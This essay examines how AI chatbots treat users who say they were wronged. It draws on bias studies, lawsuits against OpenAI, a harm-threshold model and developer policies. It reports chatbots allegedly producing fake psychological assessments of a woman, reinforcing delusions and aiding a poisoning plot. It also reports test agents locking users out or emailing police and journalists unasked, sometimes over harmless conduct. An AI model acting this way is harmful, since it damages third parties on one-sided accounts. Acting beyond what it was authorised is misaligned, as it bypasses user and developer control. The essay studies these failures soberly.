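Even a model that hears from both people may not treat them alike. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (Lee, August 2026) gave six models a dispute between a student and a professor who each claimed that the other had struck first. One had a bruised face and a medical report, while the other claimed to have a broken foot but had no report. Lee ran the dispute 200 times with the student holding the report and 200 times with the professor holding it, then counted how often the models advised each person on how to stay safe or get help.

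The table shows how many times a model gave this protective advice only to the person with the report.

| Model | Student has the report | Professor has the report |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 130 | 3 at most |
| Qwen3-235B | 144 | 44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 61 | 95 |

In the first three models, the report helped the student much more than the professor. When the professor had it, these models usually gave protective advice to both people. Claude showed the opposite pattern. Gemini and Grok nearly always protected both people, whoever had the report. So it would be wrong to say that AI models in general favour the weaker party.

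In another of Lee's tests, two people had the same eye injury and blamed each other, and three of six models favored the person with the higher-status job. With no occupations given, all six models treated the two equally every time. When one became a surgeon and the other a painter, Gemini blamed the painter in 146 of 200 runs, Qwen in 171 and Grok in 193. Claude, GPT and Llama almost never blamed either more than the other. Lee suggests that it is easy to imagine a swinging paintbrush injuring an eye, so the models that blamed the painter may have been responding to the job's tools as much as its status.

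Lee, an independent researcher, classified all the replies alone, although an automated check agreed with the classifications. In the dispute between the student and the professor, the report always came with the bruise, so the visible injury to the face could have caused some of the effect. Each test used only one story, and a different quarrel might give different results.

There is more evidence about gender. In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) produced four versions of each of 11,270 Reddit conflicts, varying whether the writer and the other person were men or women. Four models judged whether the writer was at fault. Making the writer a woman reduced the odds that the writer was blamed by 9 to 52%, depending on the model. Making the other person a woman multiplied those odds by 2.7 to 9.2.

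In one example, the writer refuses to move near his partner's university because he doubts the degree will justify the rent and debt. All four models cleared him when his partner was a man, but three blamed him when his partner was a woman. His conduct was the same in both versions, so the models' judgments depended on whom it affected. People do something similar when sympathy for a victim leads them to blame someone more, but the models need not feel anything to judge this way.

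The effect is smaller than the odds suggest. The models blamed the writer in only 4 to 25% of cases, so multiplying the odds can still leave most verdicts unchanged. Changing one person's gender altered 5 to 19% of verdicts, and some of those changes went against women. The net shift in women's favour was 1.7 to 5.2% of all comparisons. The rewriting was also imperfect, as readers identified the intended gender correctly in 88% of a sample.

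Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, studied how models respond to people who admit to bad behaviour. They wrote 1,298 scenarios in which the user describes mistreating someone, such as by secretly spending money shared with a partner. They gave ten models a male and a female version of each. In conflicts between partners, the models put all the blame on men about 23 percentage points more often than on women, on average. They also used more punishing language with men and showed women more empathy. In public conflicts, such as disputes at work, the gap in full blame was only about 6 points.

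The study's design may explain why the gap was so much larger for couples. Every couple was a man and a woman, so changing the user's gender also changed the victim's. In the public conflicts, only the user's gender changed. If the victim's gender matters more, as Sharma and colleagues found, much of the 23-point gap could come from models judging people more harshly for mistreating a woman. Si and colleagues also used only Gemini 3 Pro, one of the ten models they were testing, to score the replies. If it shares the other models' bias, it might rate the same sentence as harsher when the user is a man.

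### Whether a model would harm the accused

These studies measured whom models approved of, blamed, comforted or protected, but none measured whether a model would harm the accused after hearing a victim's account. A model that blames your friend's colleague may still advise your friend to talk to him calmly, just as a person can think someone guilty without wanting him to suffer.

The nearest evidence comes from the set of harmful statements, where models approved of the user's action in 47% of their explicit verdicts. Some statements involved hurting another person, such as keeping someone waiting out of spite. But others involved lying, irresponsibility or self-harm, so the 47% doesn't measure how readily models approve of revenge. It also doesn't show whether models would approve of the same act more often if the user first described being wronged.

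A chatbot could do harm by helping the user or, if it can send messages, by acting for her. For example, your friend might ask it to write a letter to the colleague's manager. Researchers could test how her distress affects the letter by giving a model versions of her account that make the same accusations but differ in how distressed she sounds, and asking for a letter from each. If greater distress led the model to demand a heavier punishment or add accusations she had never made, her distress would be making the model more harmful to the colleague, whether or not it felt anything for her.

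## How an AI system should answer a user who says they were wronged

A company that offers a chatbot has to decide how the chatbot should respond when someone like your friend asks for a letter to her colleague's manager. Writing whatever she wants may help her punish a man who did little wrong, but refusing may abandon someone who was mistreated and has nobody else to ask. Several people have gone to court claiming that ChatGPT helped a user harm them or a relative.

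### What people have alleged in court

In April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. *Complaint* (2026), which the law firm Edelson PC filed for her, alleges that her former boyfriend asked GPT-4o to analyse their breakup and that its answers favoured him. GPT-4o allegedly wrote dozens of reports about her in the style of a psychological assessment. One gave him a "Final Integrity Score" of 96% and her 26%. Others described her attempts to get him help as covert abuse. He allegedly sent the reports to her friends, family, colleagues and clients.

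If this is true, the chatbot not only agreed with him but may also have made his complaints more convincing to others. People know whose side a man is on when he complains about his ex-girlfriend, but they may mistake a document with headings and scores for an expert's opinion. Doe alleges that some reports even claimed to follow a clinical citation style that doesn't exist.

Doe had not seen the chat logs when she sued. Her lawyers relied mainly on the reports he had sent her and his own descriptions of his conversations, so we can't tell how much of the reports he dictated. A chatbot that volunteered the scores would be more at fault than one that filled in a form he had designed, but neither would have any basis for scoring a woman it had never heard from.

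OpenAI said it had suspended the man's account and was reviewing the complaint. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, it agreed to keep him blocked but rejected Doe's other requests, such as telling her if he tried to return. On 13 April a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The temporary order didn't settle whether her allegations were true. Police had arrested the man in January over alleged bomb threats and an assault, but a court found him unfit to stand trial.

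In another case, the chatbot's role is uncertain. Federal prosecutors in Pittsburgh obtained a stalking indictment against Brett Dadig, a self-proclaimed influencer, in December 2025. He pleaded guilty in March 2026 to charges involving 11 women, and in October a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison, according to CBS News' *Self-proclaimed Pittsburgh influencer sentenced to nearly 4 years in prison*. According to the indictment, he said ChatGPT had told him that God's plan was for him to build a platform and stand out. We have only his word for that, and the remark isn't about the women, so it tells us little about how a chatbot treats people whom its user accuses.

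In the most serious case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI in California state court, and his sued separately in federal court. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, his estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he wasn't crazy and eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. In April 2026 a federal judge let both suits continue, reasoning that whether ChatGPT's handling of delusions caused Adams's death is a different question from whether it caused her son's. In November, Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* still listed the killing among the cases over which OpenAI is being sued.

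Doe and Soelberg's estate each allege that the chatbot user in their case was delusional. Doe's former boyfriend allegedly believed that helicopters were watching him because he had found a cure for sleep apnoea. He isn't much like your friend, so these cases are poor evidence about ordinary sympathy. Even a chatbot that recognised every delusion could write your friend an unfair letter.

A suit from November 2026 is somewhat closer to an everyday conflict. James Gates, of North Carolina, alleges that ChatGPT helped his estranged wife plan to poison him after she complained to it about their marriage. According to Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband*, he alleges that she told ChatGPT she was asking about a poisonous plant to protect herself, because he might feed it to her. When she asked whether the poison would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly replied that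 she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

Prosecutors charged Gates's wife with attempted murder but dropped the case in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to the police. Gates also alleges that his wife had delusions about him, although CBS News' *Man sues OpenAI, alleges ChatGPT aided wife in murder plot against him* quotes him saying she "didn't fit the mold of a 'vulnerable' user".

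A woman whose husband really was poisoning her might ask similar questions. The chatbot could have told her to see a doctor, ask for a blood test and call the police, which would help someone who feared poison but be useless to a poisoner.

These complaints are one-sided accounts too, which lawyers wrote to win their cases. In such lawsuits, OpenAI and other companies have argued that what a chatbot writes is free speech and that product liability law doesn't apply to it. They also deny that chatbots are directly responsible for their users' crimes. Anyone who is already furious with OpenAI after reading about Doe is reacting to one side's account, much as you were after dinner with your friend.

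### Comfort, a verdict and a letter

Suppose Tom tells a chatbot that his ex-partner, Leah, went through his phone after they split up and sent his private messages to his friends. He feels humiliated, can't sleep and wants comfort. The next day he asks whether Leah is an abuser. The day after that, he asks the chatbot to write a letter to the hospital where she looks after patients' records, saying that she can't be trusted with private information and should lose her job.

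All of this may be true, but the chatbot has no way to check. Leah might say that the messages showed Tom taking money from their joint account, and that she sent them only to a friend who was about to lend him more.

Some people would say that an AI system should believe Tom. Most people who say someone hurt them probably were hurt, and disbelief can do a real victim lasting damage. A chatbot can't interview witnesses, so doubting Tom would upset him without bringing it any closer to the truth. It also doesn't have to act as a judge, because the hospital can hear from Leah before it acts against her. Tom may have nobody else to talk to at two in the morning. Lawyers and victims' advocates also take one person's side and leave the judging to others.

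On this view, the chatbot would comfort Tom by telling him that Leah had betrayed him. It would agree that her behaviour was abusive, then write the strongest letter his account could support.

Leah can use the same chatbot. If she says that Tom stole from her and is now trying to get her sacked, it will accept her account too and write to his employer. A policy of believing victims therefore means believing any user who makes an accusation, including offenders who use DARVO. A lawyer's client faces an opponent who can also hire a lawyer, but Leah may not know about the letter about her until her manager calls her in. The hospital might not investigate carefully, especially if the letter is calm, well organised and seems professionally written.

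A neutral chatbot would avoid taking sides. It would say that Tom was having an awful week, ask whether Leah might have had a reason, decline to call her an abuser, and suggest that he speak to her before writing to anybody.

There is a good case for the chatbot staying neutral, because it has heard only one side and even sincere people leave out facts that don't suit them. Tom can look for what is missing, for instance by asking his friends exactly what Leah sent. He may also have done something he should apologise for, and a chatbot's approval could make him less willing to apologise. A neutral chatbot could also talk to both Tom and Leah without telling each of them that the other was to blame.

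But a human mediator hears from both people, whereas the chatbot would have to invent Leah's reasons. Tom might fairly object that it was making excuses for someone it knew nothing about. If Leah had beaten him, asking him to consider her feelings would be cruel, and advising him to talk to her could endanger him. Staying neutral can also favour a wrongdoer, who may be content for nothing to happen.

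A more flexible approach is for the chatbot to support Tom freely, but to make any help against Leah depend on the evidence and on how much harm it could do. Tom's distress is real whoever caused it, so the chatbot can respond to it without deciding what Leah did. Helping him sleep doesn't harm her, but the letter could get her fired, so the chatbot should be more careful with it.

The chatbot would then comfort Tom without questioning him. When he asked for a verdict, it could judge the act he described rather than Leah's character. It might say that sharing someone's private messages with his friends is a serious breach of trust, but that one incident isn't enough to call her an abuser. It would ask what he hoped the letter would achieve and how he knew what she had done. It would not claim that she mishandles patients' records, because he has given no reason to think so. It might also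 point out that the hospital probably isn't the right place to complain about a private quarrel, and help him ask his friends to delete the messages.

An AI system can probably show care without expressing approval, since approval affected how right people felt in Cheng and colleagues' experiments and a warm tone did not. Talking about how Tom feels may be less likely to make him retaliate against Leah than going over what she did, because a focus on fairness made some observers more willing to punish. But those observers were thinking about someone else's loss, so the effect could be different for a person who feels wronged himself.

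The main objection to asking for evidence is that it favours people who have documents. Abuse at home often leaves none, and a controlling partner may keep better records than the person he controls. The chatbot also can't tell whether a screenshot is genuine, and its response to a document may depend on who holds it, as in Lee's tests.

The chatbot can often reduce this problem by changing the letter instead of asking for proof. Tom could sign a letter that describes only what he saw himself and asks the hospital to hear from Leah. In an emergency, the chatbot should not ask for proof. If Tom wrote that Leah was outside his door with a knife, it should tell him to call the police at once, even though he might be lying.

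This approach is the most convincing of the three, but also the vaguest. A company can't train a chatbot to be "more careful" with letters without some idea of how likely it must be that an accusation is true before the chatbot should help.

### How likely an accusation must be

Suppose that a share *p* of the users who make a particular request have given an accurate account. Helping someone whose account is false does an amount of harm *h* to an innocent person. Refusing someone whose account is true costs that person *r*. Helping everyone is better than refusing everyone when

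*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *h*

which is the same as

*p* > *h* / (*h* + *r*)

The numbers in the next two tables are invented. They measure harm in arbitrary units.

| Request | Harm to an innocent accused (*h*) | Cost of refusing a real victim (*r*) | Share of accurate accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Verdict that she is an abuser | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Letter demanding her dismissal | 60 | 10 | 86% |

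The second table shows the total harm if 100 people make each request. Each cell gives the harm from helping all of them, then the harm from refusing all of them.

| Accurate accounts | Comfort | Verdict | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 40 or 600 | 400 or 300 | 2,400 or 600 |
| 80 of 100 | 20 or 800 | 200 or 400 | 1,200 or 800 |
| 90 of 100 | 10 or 900 | 100 or 450 | 600 or 900 |

If 60 accounts are accurate, the chatbot should give only comfort. If 80 are, it should also give the verdict, and if 90 are, it should write the letter too.

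No single threshold works for all these requests. Suppose 80 of the 100 accounts are accurate. If the company uses the 86% threshold for letters on every request, the chatbot will refuse to comfort anyone, which causes 800 units of harm instead of 20. If the company uses the 9% threshold for comfort on every request, the chatbot will write all 100 letters, which causes 1,200 units of harm instead of 800.

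The threshold can also vary between requests of the same kind. If Tom's letter described only what he saw and asked the hospital to look into it, the harm to an innocent Leah might fall from 60 to 10. The chatbot could then help if just over half of such accounts were accurate. If he had seen her reading patients' files at home, refusing him could hurt the patients too. Raising the harm of refusing from 10 to 40 would lower the threshold for the original letter from 86% to 60%.

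The calculation treats each account as either accurate or false, although most are probably incomplete. It also ignores harm to the guilty. Even if Leah did exactly what Tom says, she may not deserve to lose her job. People who want a letter may be less truthful than people who want comfort, or more truthful because they expect somebody to check. Nobody knows what share of either group's accounts is accurate.

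A chatbot's policy also affects far more people than one friend's decision. If a million users asked for a letter like Tom's and 80% of their accounts were accurate, a chatbot that always agreed would write 200,000 letters based on inaccurate accounts. A friend who believed everyone she knew might write two or three such letters in her lifetime.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

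OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. In the 2025 editions, OpenAI told models to assume that users mean well, but not to be sycophantic. A model could empathise with a user's reasons for holding a view, but it wasn't supposed to change its own position just to agree with the user. By that standard, a chatbot can understand why Tom calls Leah an abuser without calling her one itself.

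In October 2025 OpenAI extended its mental health guidance to cover signs of delusion and mania. It asked models to acknowledge what users with these signs feel without reinforcing false or harmful beliefs. This is close to caring for a user without supporting their accusation. If the allegations in the Doe and Soelberg cases are true, GPT-4o failed to do this.

In the new constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to. It suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and ask which response would be best for the whole group. Claude should refuse some tasks even if only one user in a thousand, or in a million, could use them to hurt others. It can help with other tasks even if most people asking have bad intentions, because little harm could follow or the benefits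 are large. The invented example with Tom and Leah uses the same reasoning.

Anthropic also expects Claude to meet the standards of a conscientious professional, which include not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people it works for. That gives Leah some protection, although she isn't part of the conversation. Whether a letter would harm her wrongly still depends on what she did.

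Such rules describe how a company wants its models to behave, but the models may behave differently. For example, GPT-5 and an earlier Claude model accepted both sides' accounts of the same conflict.

Doe is asking the court for a more specific rule that would stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style psychological analyses of identifiable people, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026). If the chatbot did what she alleges, such a ban would have prevented the reports. Honest users would lose little, because no reputable psychologist would score a stranger's integrity from her ex-boyfriend's complaints. But the court would have to word the ban so that a woman who asks whether her husband's behaviour is dangerous could still learn the warning signs of abuse, which a chatbot can explain without diagnosing him.

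### Agents that report people unasked

In the examples so far, Tom decides whether to send the letter. An AI *agent*, a model that can use tools such as email to carry out tasks, might send a letter without asking him.

In May 2025 Anthropic described something similar in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on testing the model. When testers gave the model access to a computer system, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and instructions to act boldly, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of the system or emailing journalists and the police. Anthropic warned that this could go wrong if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information. A one-sided account can easily be incomplete and misleading.

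Later that year, Anthropic researchers tested several companies' models with Petri, a tool that runs simulated conversations automatically. Some models tried to report companies for clearly harmless conduct, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. The researchers suspected that the models were following a familiar story rather than weighing the harm. Tom's account also resembles a familiar story, with a cruel ex-partner and an employer who doesn't know what she is like, so a model like these might act on it without weighing the harm.

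An agent's instructions and tools also affect whether it reports misconduct. In *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), Agrawal and colleagues staged cases of misconduct and found that rates of reporting to outsiders varied widely between families of models. Telling an agent to act morally raised the rate substantially. A more complex task lowered it, as did more tools and a detailed procedure to follow. A company could therefore unintentionally make an agent more likely to report people by adding a sentence about ethics to its instructions.

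In these tests, the agents mostly came across incriminating material while doing another task. No victim described what she had suffered, so the results don't show whether a moving account makes an agent more likely to act against the accused. Developers have since replaced many of the models, so today's agents may behave differently.

In its 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI said that a model shouldn't look for evidence that someone intends harm, or intervene outside the conversation by messaging other people, unless a user or developer has told it to. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 constitution that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders could be right in principle once Claude had exhausted other options, but that for now Claude should treat unauthorised reporting as basically ruled out. Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, mistakes could do serious harm, and society has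 no established way of handling reports from an AI.

An agent that never contacts anyone will stay silent even when it is right and somebody is in danger. But a company can still review conversations and report a threat itself. OpenAI did so in 2026, after a former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month. According to International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Analyst Sentenced After OpenAI Reported His ChatGPT Plans*, OpenAI alerted the FBI, and sheriff's deputies compared his chats with threatening messages the woman had kept. The deputies checked on her and arrested him. He pleaded guilty to charges including aggravated stalking, and a judge gave him eight years of probation.

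The evidence in that case was much stronger than anything Tom's chatbot has. The analyst had described his own plans, and the messages on the woman's phone supported what he had written. Tom is describing what somebody else did, and nobody has checked his account.

A company's review of an account can also fail. Doe alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down her former boyfriend's account in August 2025, and that an employee then decided the shutdown was a mistake. OpenAI restored the account, even though it allegedly contained the names of people he was targeting.

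If Tom's agent can send email, it should show him the draft and let him send it himself. He may be less angry in the morning, and waiting until then would do him little harm, but he couldn't take the letter back once the hospital had read it.
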